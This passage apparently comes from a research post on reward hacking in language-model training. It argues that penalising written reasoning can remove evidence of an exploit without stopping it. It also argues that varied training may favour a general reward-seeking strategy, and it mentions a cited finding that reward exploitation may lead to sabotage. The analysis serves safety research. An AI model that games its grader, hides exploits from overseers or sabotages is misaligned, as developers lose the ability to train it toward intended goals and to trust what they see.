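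Making the penalty potential-based would not help, because a deterrent has to change which behaviour is best, and a potential-based term can't do that. The written reasoning is also one of the few places where a developer can see an exploit, so penalising the reasoning can remove the evidence without stopping the exploit.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers train language models on many kinds of task at once, each with its own reward. One hypothesis is that more varied training, with the amount of computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not it is what the developer wanted.

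As a simplified example, suppose a developer plans 10,000 training runs, split evenly among environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be rewarded, and so become more common, in 1,000 runs. With 1,000 environments, it can be rewarded in only 10. Reward-seeking can earn reward in all 10,000 runs in either case, so variety weakens the tricks that compete with it but not reward-seeking itself. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Taylor and co-authors that models that learn to exploit rewards may go on to worse misbehaviour, such as sabotage. That finding does not show that variety makes exploitation more likely.

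If the hypothesis is right, an exploitable bonus in a single environment may matter more than its share of training suggests. A model that has learned elsewhere to look for what the grader rewards may quickly find an exploit that a model relying on chance would never find in 10 runs, and each success would reinforce the habit of looking. A trial run on that environment alone could miss the danger, because the model there would not have learned the habit. Replacing the bonus with a potential-based term would leave a model with this habit nothing extra to gain over a whole response, but it would still have an incentive to search for errors in the outcome reward.
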